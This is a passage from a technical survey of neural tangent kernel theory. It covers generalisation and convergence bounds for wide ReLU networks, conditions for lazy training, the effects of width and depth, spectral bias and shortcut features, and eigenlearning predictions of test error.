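The minimum is over linearised models whose weights in each layer lie within $B$ of their initial values, and the test error is the average along the path. A larger $B$ allows a better fit but raises the second term. The bound does not get worse as the network gets wider, and it distinguishes true labels from random ones. In the two-layer case, random labels have a margin of at most $1/\sqrt{20n}$, so fitting them requires $B$ to be at least of order $\sqrt n$, and the second term then no longer shrinks with more data.

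Cao and Gu need a width of order $n^7$, and the exponent comes from their regret argument. They bound the length of the path by the number of steps times the largest step, which gives a radius of order $1/\epsilon$. Within a radius $\rho$, their bound on the linearisation error of a deep ReLU network is of order $\rho^{4/3}/m^{1/6}$. Keeping this below $\epsilon$ requires a width of order $1/\epsilon^{14}$, which becomes $n^7$ because the proof sets $\epsilon$ to order $1/\sqrt n$. Ji and Telgarsky's argument for the shorter path relies on the margin, which Cao and Gu do not assume in general.

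Ji and Telgarsky show that SGD, using each example once, reaches a test error of $\epsilon$ with about $1/(\gamma^2\epsilon)$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. For the 2-XOR data this is about $d^2$ examples at a constant error, which they note matches a known lower bound for any classifier based on the same kernel. Gradient descent on a fixed training set needs a different argument, because the weights depend on all the examples at once. Ji and Telgarsky bound the Rademacher complexity of the networks that training can reach, which measures how well such networks can match random signs on the training inputs. If no neuron moves farther than $\rho$, this complexity is at most $\rho\sqrt{m/n}$. Their bound on the movement is proportional to $1/\sqrt m$, so the width $m$ cancels and the number of examples needed is of order $1/(\gamma^4\epsilon^2)$.

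### Recent rates for deep ReLU networks

For deep networks, early bounds of this kind fell only as $1/\sqrt n$, and some grew exponentially with depth. One corollary of Cao and Gu, for data that the last hidden layer's random features can separate, contains a factor of $2^D$. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, remove both weaknesses. They assume that the tangent features of a deep ReLU network at initialisation separate the training data with margin $\gamma$. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, with a total training time (steps times step size) of order $n$, then reaches an average expected loss on new data of order

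$$\frac{D^6}{\gamma^2 n},$$

up to logarithms. The dependence on $n$ and $\gamma$ is the best possible, apart from logarithms.

Earlier work got exponential factors because it bounded the change in each layer by the change in the layer below, which multiplies a constant by itself $D$ times. Li, Guo and colleagues first prove a polynomial bound that holds for any finite set of inputs if the width exceeds a multiple of the logarithm of the set's size. They then cover the whole sphere of inputs with a fine grid. The number of grid points is exponential in the depth, but the required width depends on the logarithm of that number, which does not grow exponentially.

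The required widths are still large. Reaching a low training loss takes a width of order $D^{16}/\gamma^8$, where the exponent of the depth is six lower than in an earlier result by Chen and colleagues. The theorem on test error requires a width larger by a factor of $n^3$ times the input dimension. Li and colleagues list only the smaller width when they compare their result with earlier work, but their proof supports that width only for training loss. For two-layer networks, Lei and colleagues have proved the $1/(\gamma^2 n)$ rate with a width of order $1/\gamma^8$. It is not known whether deep networks can also achieve this rate without a width polynomial in $n$.

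Li and colleagues tested the rate on the 2-XOR distribution, where the theory predicts an error proportional to $d^2/n$. They trained two-layer networks with 128 units for 500 steps and found a test error of about $0.15\,d^2/n$, whether they varied $n$ at $d = 6$ or $d$ at $n = 64$. The agreement is encouraging because the theorem requires a far greater width. But the experiment does not test the dependence on depth, and in six dimensions the distribution has only 64 points, many of which also appear in the training data.

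### Other learning problems

Because the regret argument allows a different loss at every step, theorists have extended it to problems without a fixed training set. In adversarial training, an attacker perturbs each input before the network trains on it. The loss remains convex in the network's output, and the comparison point is a nearby set of weights that withstands the attacks. In neural bandits, a learner repeatedly chooses an option and sees only that option's reward, and the proofs apply linear bandit methods to the tangent features. Temporal-difference learning, which trains a network to predict future rewards partly from its own later predictions, does not follow the gradient of any fixed loss. For linear models, however, its average update has a favourable inner product with the direction to the solution, and near-linearity extends this property to wide networks.

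## Conditions on width, scale and training time

Each convergence proof so far fixes a network, a loss and a scaling, and then finds a width at which the argument works. Whether a surrogate tracks a network also depends on the scale of the output and the length of training, and width can often be traded against them.

### Comparing the loss with the features

Chizat and colleagues derive a general criterion from a single gradient step. Let $h$ be the forward map and $y$ the vector of labels. The Jacobian $Dh(w)$ is the matrix whose rows are the tangent features of the training examples, and the second derivative $D^2h(w)$ measures how fast those features change as the weights $w$ move. A step of size $\eta$ on the loss $F$ moves the weights by $\eta\|\nabla F\|$. It lowers the loss by about $\eta\|\nabla F\|^2$ and changes the Jacobian by at most about $\eta\|\nabla F\|\,\|D^2h\|$. Training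 is lazy if the relative change in the loss is much larger than the relative change in the Jacobian:

$$\frac{\|\nabla F(w_0)\|}{F(w_0)} \gg \frac{\|D^2h(w_0)\|}{\|Dh(w_0)\|}.$$

For the squared loss, $F = \tfrac12\|h-y\|^2$, and the gradient has a length of about $\|Dh\|\,\|h-y\|$. Apart from a factor of 2, the condition becomes

$$\kappa_h = \|h(w_0)-y\|\,\frac{\|D^2h(w_0)\|}{\|Dh(w_0)\|^2} \ll 1.$$

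This number is the ratio of two distances. The weights have to move about $\|h-y\|/\|Dh\|$ to fit the labels, and the Jacobian changes by its own size over a distance of about $\|Dh\|/\|D^2h\|$. Training is lazy if the first distance is much shorter than the second.

The estimate of the gradient is optimistic because $\|Dh\|$ describes the direction in which the model learns fastest. The weights must move farther to fit the slower components of the residual.

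### Scale without width

Multiplying the model by $\alpha$ multiplies both derivatives by $\alpha$, so

$$\kappa_{\alpha h} = \frac1\alpha\,\|\alpha h(w_0)-y\|\,\frac{\|D^2h(w_0)\|}{\|Dh(w_0)\|^2}.$$

If the initial output is zero, $\kappa_{\alpha h}$ falls as $1/\alpha$. Otherwise the residual grows with $\alpha$, and $\kappa_{\alpha h}$ levels off at a positive value.

This calculation does not require a neural network. For example, the model $h = aw - 1$ has two weights, which start at $a = w = 1$, so its initial output is zero. When $\alpha h$ is trained on a single label of 1, $\kappa_{\alpha h} = 1/(2\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 1$, training has to raise $aw$ to 2, so each weight grows to 1.41 and the tangent kernel, which is proportional to $a^2+w^2$, doubles. With $\alpha = 50$, $aw$ only has to reach 1.02, so each weight grows by 0.01 and the kernel by 2%.

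Larger initial weights have the same effect in some networks. In a ReLU network with $q$ layers and no biases, multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^q$. Starting from weights $c$ times as large is therefore equivalent to choosing $\alpha = c^q$, and training becomes lazy as $c$ grows, as long as the initial output stays bounded. The effect of width depends on the prefactor $s$ that multiplies the sum over neurons. For a two-layer network of width $m$ whose neurons' contributions average to zero, Chizat and colleagues bound the expected $\kappa_h$ by order $1/\sqrt m + 1/(sm)$. With the usual $s = 1/\sqrt m$, this bound is of order $1/\sqrt m$.

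### How long the approximation lasts

The criterion describes only one step, and small errors can accumulate over a long run. To compare runs with different $\alpha$, Chizat and colleagues divide the loss by $\alpha^2$, since a larger output would otherwise speed up training. The residual then satisfies $dr/dt = -K(t)\,r$ with $K = Dh\,Dh^\top$, which contains no $\alpha$. They prove that if the initial output is zero, the outputs of the model and its linearisation differ by order $1/\alpha$ over any fixed training time $T$. The constant in this bound grows exponentially with $T$ for a general smooth loss, but only as $T^2$ for the squared loss.

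Boix-Adserà and Littwin (2023), in *Tight conditions for when the NTK approximation is valid*, reduce $T^2$ to $T$. Let $R_0$ be the initial loss, and let $\mathrm{Lip}(Dh)$ be the fastest rate at which the Jacobian changes with the weights in a ball around the start. They define

$$\kappa = \frac{T}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{Lip}(Dh)\,\sqrt{R_0}$$

and prove that under gradient flow on the squared loss, the gap between the outputs at time $T$ is at most

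$$\min\big(6\kappa\sqrt{R_0},\ \sqrt{8R_0}\big),$$

provided the ball has a radius of at least $\sqrt{TR_0}/\alpha$. The second term is trivial, because both residuals start with length $\sqrt{2R_0}$ and neither can grow.

With $\alpha = 100$, $T = 10$ and the other constants equal to 1, $\kappa$ is 0.1 and the gap is at most 0.6. This is a modest guarantee, since the initial residual has length 1.41. The earlier bound was $T\,\mathrm{Lip}(h)^2\,\kappa\sqrt{R_0}$, where $\mathrm{Lip}(h)$ is the fastest rate at which the outputs change with the weights. If $\mathrm{Lip}(h)$ is also 1, the earlier bound is 1.0. The difference is much larger for long runs. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.6 until $T = 1{,}000$, $\alpha$ must be 10,000 under the new bound and about 1.7 million under the earlier one.

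The improvement comes from two observations. The first is that the weights can move only by reducing the loss. The loss can fall by at most $R_0$, so the weights travel at most $\sqrt{TR_0}/\alpha$, and the Jacobian changes by at most $\varepsilon = \mathrm{Lip}(Dh)\sqrt{TR_0}/\alpha$. The second is that the residual responds only weakly to such a change. Along a direction in which the Jacobian stretches by a factor $\sigma$, the linearised residual decays as $e^{-\sigma^2T}$. Changing $\sigma$ by $\varepsilon$ changes this by about $2\sigma T\varepsilon\,e^{-\sigma^2T}$, which is at most $0.86\sqrt T\,\varepsilon$. The effect is small for large $\sigma$ because the residual has already decayed, and for small $\sigma$ because $\sigma^2$ hardly changes. Substituting the value of $\varepsilon$ gives an estimate proportional to $\kappa$. The full proof also has to handle a kernel that changes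 throughout training and whose eigenvectors can rotate.

The worst case is a $\sigma$ of about $1/\sqrt T$, and Boix-Adserà and Littwin use it to show that their bound is tight up to a constant. Their example has a single weight,

$$h(w) = aw + \tfrac12 bw^2,$$

which starts at $w = 0$, with $a = 1/\sqrt T$, $b = \mathrm{Lip}(Dh)$ and the label $\sqrt{2R_0}$. They prove that the gap at time $T$ is at least $\tfrac15\min(\kappa,1)\sqrt{R_0}$. For the numbers above, we can solve both equations exactly. At $T = 10$ the linearised output is 0.894 and the true output 0.948. The gap of 0.054 lies between the lower bound of 0.02 and the upper bound of 0.6. With $\alpha = 1{,}000$ the gap falls to 0.0054. A better theorem could therefore improve the constant 6, but without further assumptions it could not improve the dependence on $T$ and $\alpha$. In this example, the one-step criterion also gives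 the right answer, since $\kappa_{\alpha h} = \sqrt2\,\kappa$.

The theorem does not cover gradient descent with finite steps, the cross-entropy loss, or ReLU networks, whose Jacobian jumps when a unit switches. For general losses, the known bounds require either that $\alpha$ be exponential in $T$ or that the problem be well-conditioned. The classification proofs discussed earlier cover ReLU, finite steps and the logistic loss, but they bound the network's loss, not its distance from the linearised path.

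### Bounds that hold for all times

If the slowest direction is not too slow, the surrogate can track the network forever. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in the survey *Deep learning*, state the condition for the squared loss as

$$\mathrm{Lip}(Dh)\,\|y-h(w_0)\| < \tfrac14\,\sigma_{\min}^2,$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the initial Jacobian, so that $\sigma_{\min}^2$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel matrix. This resembles $\kappa_h < \tfrac14$, but with the slowest direction in place of the fastest. The weights then never move farther than $2\|y-h(w_0)\|/\sigma_{\min}$, which is too short a distance to halve $\sigma_{\min}$, so the loss decays exponentially, as in the squared-loss proof. The theorem also bounds the gap between the network and its linearisation at all times, including on new inputs.

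The one-weight example satisfies this condition for $\alpha$ above 57. At $\alpha = 100$, its gap peaks at 0.061 around time 15 and then shrinks, because both models end up fitting the label. The finite-time bound instead keeps rising until it reaches the trivial value of 2.83.

Misiakiewicz and Montanari give a related condition that depends on the labels. They replace $\|y-h(w_0)\|/\sigma_{\min}$ with the distance the linearised model has to move, which is much shorter if the labels lie mostly along fast directions. They use a fixed-point argument to prove that a perfect fit exists close to the linearised one, but they do not prove that gradient flow finds it.

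Chizat and colleagues prove a bound of order $1/\alpha$ that holds for all time if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some positive constant everywhere. The logistic loss is not strongly convex, because its curvature approaches zero for large outputs. They also show that when a model has too few parameters to fit the data, gradient flow with large $\alpha$ still converges exponentially, but in general only to a local minimum.

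Bounds that hold for all time are of little use when $\sigma_{\min}$ is tiny. Chizat and colleagues found that their linearised image networks were badly conditioned. Training on such problems usually stops long before convergence, so a finite-time bound is more informative.

### How many units are enough

For a two-layer network, the all-time condition turns into a count of parameters. Bartlett and colleagues consider smooth activations, standard Gaussian inputs in $d$ dimensions and a prefactor of $\alpha/\sqrt m$, and train only the hidden weights. If $n \ge d$, then $\sigma_{\min}$ is at least of order $\alpha\sqrt d$ and $\mathrm{Lip}(Dh)$ is at most of order $\alpha\sqrt{nd/m}$. If the initial output is zero, the residual is of order $\sqrt n$. Inserting these estimates gives

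$$md \ge C\,\frac{n^2}{\alpha^2}$$

for some constant $C$. With $\alpha = 1$, the number of trained weights, $md$, must exceed the square of the number of examples. A larger $\alpha$ lowers the requirement until the only remaining condition is that $\sigma_{\min}$ be positive, for which order $n\log n$ weights suffice. This is nearly the minimum, since a Jacobian with fewer than $n$ columns cannot have rank $n$. With an ordinary random start, the residual grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and a large $\alpha$ gains nothing.

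Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, had already obtained the $n^2$ count for gradient descent with a finite step size. They use random matrix theory to bound the singular values of the whole Jacobian, whereas Du and colleagues add up the changes in individual kernel entries. For random inputs, they show that about $(n/d)\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps are enough to reduce the error by a factor $\epsilon$.

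The last column of the table gives the width for 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, with all unspecified constants set to 1.

| Result | Network and data | Sufficient size | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | ReLU; unit inputs, no two parallel | $m \sim n^6/\lambda_0^4$ | over $10^{18}$ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | ReLU; random unit inputs, $d \le n \lesssim d^2$ | $md \sim n^4/d^2$ | 1,000,000 |
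| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU; same inputs | $md \sim n^2$ | 10,000 |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Smooth activation; Gaussian inputs; $\alpha = 1$ | $md \sim n^2$ | 10,000 |
| Bartlett and colleagues | The same, with agreement on new inputs | $m \gg n^5/d^4$ | well over 10,000,000 |
| Bartlett and colleagues | The same, with zero initial output and $\alpha \to \infty$ | $md \sim n\log n$ | 70 |

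Much of the improvement after the first row comes from stronger assumptions about the data. Random inputs in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal, which keeps the smallest eigenvalue large. Ji and Telgarsky proved that for classification with a fixed margin, the width need only grow polylogarithmically with $n$. The table also shows that agreement on new inputs can require far more than a perfect fit does, although Bartlett and colleagues do not expect their condition for agreement to be tight.

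### Why wide networks become linear

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, argue that rescaling does not explain the behavior of wide networks. The number $\kappa_h$ is the product of the residual and the ratio $\|D^2h\|/\|Dh\|^2$. Multiplying a model by a large $\alpha$ is equivalent to dividing the labels by $\alpha$, which shrinks the residual. In an ordinary wide network, the residual stays of order 1 and the ratio shrinks instead.

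They also reject the common explanation that the weights hardly move, because the error of the Taylor expansion depends on the total distance the weights move. Each weight hardly moves, but the total distance does not shrink with width.

Liu and colleagues explain the near-linearity of wide networks through the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights. In a two-layer network of width $m$ with a smooth activation, a single input coordinate and fixed output signs, the mixed second derivatives between different units are zero. The Hessian is therefore diagonal, with entries of order $1/\sqrt m$. Its norm is its largest entry in absolute value, so it is also of order $1/\sqrt m$. The gradient has $m$ entries of the same order, but its length is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is of order 1. At a width of 10,000, the Hessian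 norm is about 0.01 and the gradient length about 1. A wide enough network is therefore nearly linear in a ball of any fixed radius. They prove the same rate, up to logarithms, for deep fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with smooth activations, where $m$ is the width of the narrowest hidden layer.

The two accounts are closer than this dispute suggests. For a two-layer network of width $m$ with prefactor $s$, the Hessian is of order $s$ and the squared gradient is of order $s^2m$. Their ratio is $1/(sm)$, which also appears in the bound of Chizat and colleagues. Increasing the width therefore makes the network linear only if $s$ shrinks more slowly than $1/m$.

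The Hessian also shows which wide networks do not become linear. Suppose that the output $f$ passes through a nonlinear function $\phi$. The Hessian of $\phi(f)$ is

$$\phi''(f)\,\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top + \phi'(f)\,H,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of $f$. The second term vanishes as the width grows, but the first is of order 1, because the gradient is. As in the earlier example of a nonlinear output, the tangent kernel therefore keeps changing during training at any width.

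A bottleneck, a narrow layer between wide ones, has a similar effect. If it contains a single unit, the layers after it compute a nonlinear function of that unit's output. This output changes by order 1 during training, so the later layers act like $\phi$.

Liu and colleagues tested both cases on 60 synthetic points in three classes. As width grew from 30 to a million, the relative change of the kernel during training fell towards zero for a linear output. It stayed large when the output passed through a softmax, which converts outputs into probabilities, or through the smooth activation swish. In the softmax comparison, the two networks had the same weights throughout training and differed only in the final softmax. For classification, it is therefore better to linearise the outputs before the softmax and treat the softmax as part of the loss. In a network of width 10,000 with a bottleneck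 of 3 to 1,000 units, the kernel's relative change fell roughly as one over the square root of the bottleneck's width.

### Depth relative to width

The infinite-width theorems keep the depth fixed. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, let both grow. Let $\beta$ be the depth divided by the width. For a randomly initialised, fully connected ReLU network, they prove that

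$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[K(x,x)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[K(x,x)]^2} \asymp e^{5\beta},$$

where $\asymp$ means up to constant factors. The ratio would be 1 if the kernel were not random. If depth and width grow in proportion, the kernel stays random however large the network becomes. It also moves. One SGD step on the input $x$ changes $K(x,x)$ by an average relative amount of order $\beta e^{5\beta}$ times the depth over the input dimension, per unit of step size. At a fixed depth this falls as $1/m$, the same rate that Lee and colleagues measured over whole training runs.

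Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, replace the constant factors by exact limits, which depend on the variance of the initial weights. Write this variance as $\sigma_w^2$ over the width of the previous layer. For ReLU networks, $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ is the edge of chaos, where gradients keep roughly the same size through the layers. Below it, in the ordered phase, gradients shrink with depth, and above it, in the chaotic phase, they grow. In the chaotic phase the ratio tends to

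$$\frac{e^{5\beta}}{2\beta}\Big(1 - \frac{1-e^{-4\beta}}{4\beta}\Big),$$

and the same formula holds at the edge of chaos if the input dimension is small compared with the width. For ten layers of 1,000 units it gives a ratio of 1.04, so the standard deviation of the kernel is about 19% of its mean. For ten layers of 100 units it is 67%, and for a network half as deep as it is wide, about 240%. Simulations at widths of 100, 200 and 500 agree well with the theory.

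In the ordered phase the ratio tends to 1, and the kernel can stay nearly constant during training. Deep networks can thus have a predictable kernel, but only where their gradients vanish. A large scale factor $\alpha$ can keep a deep network close to its own linearisation, but it cannot bring the network's kernel closer to the infinite-width kernel, because it multiplies the kernel by $\alpha^2$ and leaves the ratio unchanged.

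*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) derives corrections to the infinite-width predictions on new inputs, and these scale with the same ratio of depth to width. Hanin and Nica note that training deep ReLU networks is numerically unstable unless $\beta$ is fairly small. They conjecture that networks with a small but positive $\beta$ are stable enough to train and still learn some features.

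In networks with unequal layers, $\beta$ becomes the sum of the reciprocals of the layer widths, which suggests widening the later layers. In *MLPs at the EOC*, Terjék and González-Sánchez (2025) study fully connected networks at the edge of chaos and give layer $k$ a width of $k^2m$, so the tenth layer has 100 times as many units as the first. The sum then stays below $1.65/m$ at any depth. They prove that the initial kernel matrix differs from its limit by at most order depth$/\sqrt m$, up to logarithms, and argue that quadratic growth is necessary as well as sufficient. Their bound is better for absolute value activations than for ReLU. It covers only the initial weights, not how far the kernel moves during training.

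### Do practical networks meet these conditions?

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 pixel values each. With constants set to 1, the $n^2$ rule requires 2.5 billion hidden weights, or about 814,000 units, and the condition for agreement on new inputs requires well over three billion units. Zhang and colleagues fitted random labels on the same images almost perfectly with 512 units. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi likewise report experiments in which gradient descent fits the data once the number of parameters exceeds the number of examples by a constant factor.

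These experiments show that the bounds require far more width than optimisation does. They do not show that the surrogate accurately describes how narrow networks train, because a narrow network may fit its data by changing its features.

Longer training requires a wider network for the same guarantee. For two-layer networks with smooth, bounded activations, Boix-Adserà and Littwin show that the usual $1/\sqrt m$ scaling corresponds to $\alpha = \sqrt m$, so the gap is at most of order $T/\sqrt m$. Keeping the same bound when the training time doubles therefore requires four times the width. In the earlier example, $\alpha = 100$ corresponds to 10,000 units, and the bound was 0.6 at $T = 10$. A component of the residual with a kernel eigenvalue of 0.01 takes until $T \approx 300$ to shrink by 95%. To keep the bound at 0.6 at that time, the network would need nine million units.

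All of these conditions are sufficient, but a network that violates them may still follow its linearisation. Chizat and colleagues accept that networks with standard initialisation become lazy as their width goes to infinity, but argue that the networks that perform well are far from that limit.

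## Predictions read off the surrogate: speed, order of learning and test error

Where a coupling holds, we can predict what the network will do by solving the surrogate's equations. In the linearised model, under gradient flow on the squared loss, the error along each unit eigenvector $v_i$ of the kernel matrix $K(0)$ decays as $e^{-\lambda_i t}$, where $\lambda_i$ is its eigenvalue. The squared-loss convergence proofs use only the smallest eigenvalue, but the others determine which patterns the model learns first.

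### Smooth patterns first

This example uses three inputs on the unit circle, at angles of $-20$, 0 and 20 degrees, and the infinite-width kernel of the two-layer ReLU network. The table shows how much of the initial error remains along each eigenvector.

| Eigenvalue | Eigenvector | $t=1$ | $t=10$ | $t=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | (0.56, 0.61, 0.56) | 28% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.20 | (0.71, 0, −0.71) | 82% | 13% | under 0.1% |
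| 0.040 | (0.43, −0.79, 0.43) | 96% | 67% | 14% |

The fastest pattern is nearly constant, the next is a slope, and the slowest alternates in sign. This happens because the kernel value of two nearby inputs is large, so a step that corrects the output at one moves the output at the other in the same direction. The corrections reinforce each other when both errors have the same sign and mostly cancel when the signs differ. The label vector $(1,1,1)$ lies almost entirely along the fastest eigenvector, while 92% of the squared length of $(1,-1,1)$ lies along the slowest.

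The preference for smooth functions is known as spectral bias. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020) analyze it in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* for inputs spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions. The eigenfunctions are then spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart to sines and cosines. For large $d$, there are about $d^k/k!$ of them at degree $k$, and their eigenvalue shrinks in inverse proportion to that number.

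Arora and colleagues prove that a real network can follow these decay rates closely. If a two-layer ReLU network starts with small weights and is wide enough, then after $k$ steps of size $\eta$ the length of its residual is

$$\sqrt{\sum_i (1-\eta\lambda_i)^{2k}\,(v_i \cdot y)^2}$$

to within any chosen $\epsilon$, where the eigenvalues and eigenvectors now belong to the limit matrix $K^\infty$. The required width grows as $n^7$. They also computed these eigenvectors for two classes of MNIST and two of CIFAR-10. The true labels lay mostly along the top eigenvectors, while random labels spread almost evenly over all of them. Gradient descent fitted the true labels faster, as Zhang and colleagues had observed, and it was extremely slow on labels that Arora and colleagues placed along the bottom eigenvector.

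### Shortcuts

Learning the top eigenfunctions first can be a disadvantage. A shortcut feature predicts the labels in the training data but not elsewhere. In the Waterbirds data set, for example, 95% of the waterbirds in the training photographs have water behind them, so a network can get most labels right from the background alone. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse this problem for linear networks, which have no activation function and whose infinite-width kernel is proportional to $x \cdot x'$. Their inputs form Gaussian clusters, where cluster $k$ contains a share $\pi_k$ of the data and has mean $\mu_k$. If the means are orthogonal, the eigenfunction that points towards cluster $k$ has eigenvalue

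$$\pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2 + s,$$

where $s$ is the average variance within the clusters. A feature that most of the examples share therefore has a large eigenvalue, and the network learns it early.

The imbalance can persist after training. In the best linear fit, the feature's coefficient has size $\pi_k\|\mu_k\|/(s + \pi_k\|\mu_k\|^2)$. With means of length 1 and $s = 0.1$, the coefficient is 0.90 for a cluster with 95% of the data and 0.33 for one with 5%. Both would be 1 if the clusters had no internal variance. Lim and colleagues show that the preference can remain even when training penalises large margins, which earlier work had treated as the main cause of shortcuts.

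The proofs cover only linear networks. In two-layer ReLU convolutional networks trained on Waterbirds, the top eigenfunctions responded mainly to the background. In ResNet-18, a standard image network, shortcut labels aligned better with the top eigenfunctions than the true labels did. These measurements fit the theory but do not show that large eigenvalues cause the network to use shortcuts.

### Where training ends

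If all the eigenvalues are positive, the linearised model's prediction at a new input $x$ tends to

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + K_0(x,X)\,K(0)^{-1}\big(y - f_0(X)\big).$$

If the initial output is zero, the surrogate's prediction at $x$ after training is given by kernel regression on the labels. It is a weighted sum of the kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs, with the weights chosen to fit every label. If the initial output is not zero, part of the random initial function remains in the prediction. In very wide networks, averaging the predictions from many random starts removes most of it, because the kernel is nearly the same each time while the initial functions average to zero.

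Of all the weights that fit the data, training ends at those closest to the starting weights. Misiakiewicz and Montanari point out that if layers have different step sizes, this distance is weighted so that movement counts for less in layers with larger steps. The choice of step sizes therefore affects the final predictions as well as the speed of training.

With a single step size and zero initial output, the squared distance from the start to the final weights is

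$$y^\top K(0)^{-1} y = \sum_i \frac{(v_i \cdot y)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

For the three points on the circle, with the limit kernel, it is 2.5 for the constant labels and 69 for the alternating ones.

### A test-error bound that depends on the labels

Arora and colleagues turn this distance into a bound on test error by the same route as Ji and Telgarsky, through the Rademacher complexity of the networks that training can reach. Consider a loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the network's output. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected loss on new data is at most

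$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,y^\top (K^\infty)^{-1} y}{n}} + O\Big(\sqrt{\frac{\log(n/\lambda_0\delta)}{n}}\Big).$$

The bound requires the network to start with small weights and have a width greater than a polynomial in $n$, $1/\lambda_0$ and $1/\delta$. Beyond that width, the bound doesn't depend on the number of units. We can compute the bound's first term from the data without training a network.

The convergence theorem of Du and colleagues gives true and random labels the same guarantee, but the new bound depends on how the labels are distributed over the eigenvectors. For random labels of $\pm1$, the average of $y^\top (K^\infty)^{-1} y$ is the sum of all $1/\lambda_i$, which is at least $2n$ because the eigenvalues add up to $n/2$. The quantity under the first square root then averages at least 4, so the bound is typically too large to constrain a loss that cannot exceed 1.

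For labels $y_i = \beta \cdot x_i$ with $\beta$ of length 1, Arora and colleagues show that $y^\top (K^\infty)^{-1} y$ is at most 9, however many examples there are. With 10,000 examples, this makes the first term at most 0.042. They prove similar bounds for even powers of $\beta \cdot x$ and for sums of such functions. The bounds don't cover odd powers above the first because the power series of this kernel in $x \cdot x'$ contains only the first power and even powers.

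When Arora and colleagues replaced a growing share of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, the first term of the bound rose along with the networks' test error. But because the bound involves dividing by the smallest eigenvalues, a few wrong labels can make it large even if the predictions are still good.

### Which functions $n$ examples can teach

Bordelon and colleagues calculate the average test error of kernel regression instead of an upper bound. They use approximations from statistical physics, and Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, derive the same results in a simpler form. Both work with the eigenfunctions $\phi_i$ of the kernel over the whole distribution of inputs, which satisfy

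$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[K(x,x')\,\phi_i(x')\big] = \lambda_i\,\phi_i(x).$$

From here on, $\lambda_i$ means these eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalues of a training set's kernel matrix are roughly $n$ times as large.

Suppose that the function to learn is $\phi_i$ itself. After training on $n$ examples, the prediction contains on average a fraction $L_i$ of it, where

$$L_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}, \qquad \sum_i L_i + \frac{\delta}{\kappa} = n.$$

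Here $\delta$ is the strength of a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. This strength is zero for a model trained until it fits every label. The second equation determines $\kappa$, which falls as $n$ grows. The model learns the eigenfunctions with eigenvalues well above $\kappa$ and misses those with eigenvalues well below it.

Simon and colleagues call $L_i$ the learnability of $\phi_i$. They prove that, without a ridge penalty, the learnabilities add up to exactly $n$ for every training set and every complete set of orthogonal functions. A kernel can therefore get better at some functions only by getting worse at others. The formula for $L_i$ also assumes that the kernel's features can be replaced by Gaussian ones with the same statistics.

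If the target is $\sum_i c_i\phi_i$ and the labels contain noise of variance $\varepsilon^2$, the average squared error on new, equally noisy labels is

$$\frac{n}{n-\sum_i L_i^2}\Big(\sum_i (1-L_i)^2c_i^2 + \varepsilon^2\Big).$$

For example, suppose a kernel has 10 strong eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 0.1 and 1,000 weak ones with eigenvalue 0.001. The table gives the test error without a ridge penalty for noiseless targets of unit size, and the factor that multiplies any noise.

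| Examples | $L$, strong | $L$, weak | Error, strong target | Error, weak target | Noise factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.006 | 0.45 | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 101 |

With a hundred examples, the model learns a strong function but almost nothing about a weak one. With ten examples, its error on a weak target is above 1, the error from always predicting zero, because it fits the weak function as a combination of strong ones.

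On a sphere in high dimension $d$, kernel regression learns in stages. With on the order of $d^k$ examples, it has learned the harmonics of degree below $k$, is learning those of degree $k$, and has learned none of higher degree. Bordelon and colleagues found that their formulas closely matched the measured test errors of trained networks, including a two-layer ReLU network with 10,000 units in 30 dimensions, a deeper one with 500 units per layer, and a network trained on up to 8,000 MNIST digits. Simon and colleagues found good agreement for ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 500 units on synthetic data and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The agreement persisted in one experiment where they reduced the width to 20. The coupling theorems would require far more units, but average test error can agree even when individual predictions do not.

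### Predicting the curve from the data

To use these formulas on real data, researchers usually had to construct a large kernel matrix and compute its eigenvectors. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, avoid this step with an approximation. They first find the principal components of the inputs, the uncorrelated directions in which the data vary, with variances $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$. The approximate eigenfunctions are Hermite polynomials in these components, the natural orthogonal polynomials for Gaussian data. A polynomial of degree $\alpha_j$ in component $j$ has eigenvalue

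$$\lambda = c_k \prod_j \gamma_j^{\alpha_j}, \qquad k = \sum_j \alpha_j,$$

where the constants $c_k$ depend on the kernel. If two components have variances of 0.1 and 0.001, and $c_1 = c_2 = 1$, a linear function of the first has eigenvalue 0.1, its square has 0.01, and a linear function of the second has 0.001. The kernel therefore learns a curved function of the strong component before a straight one of the weak component.

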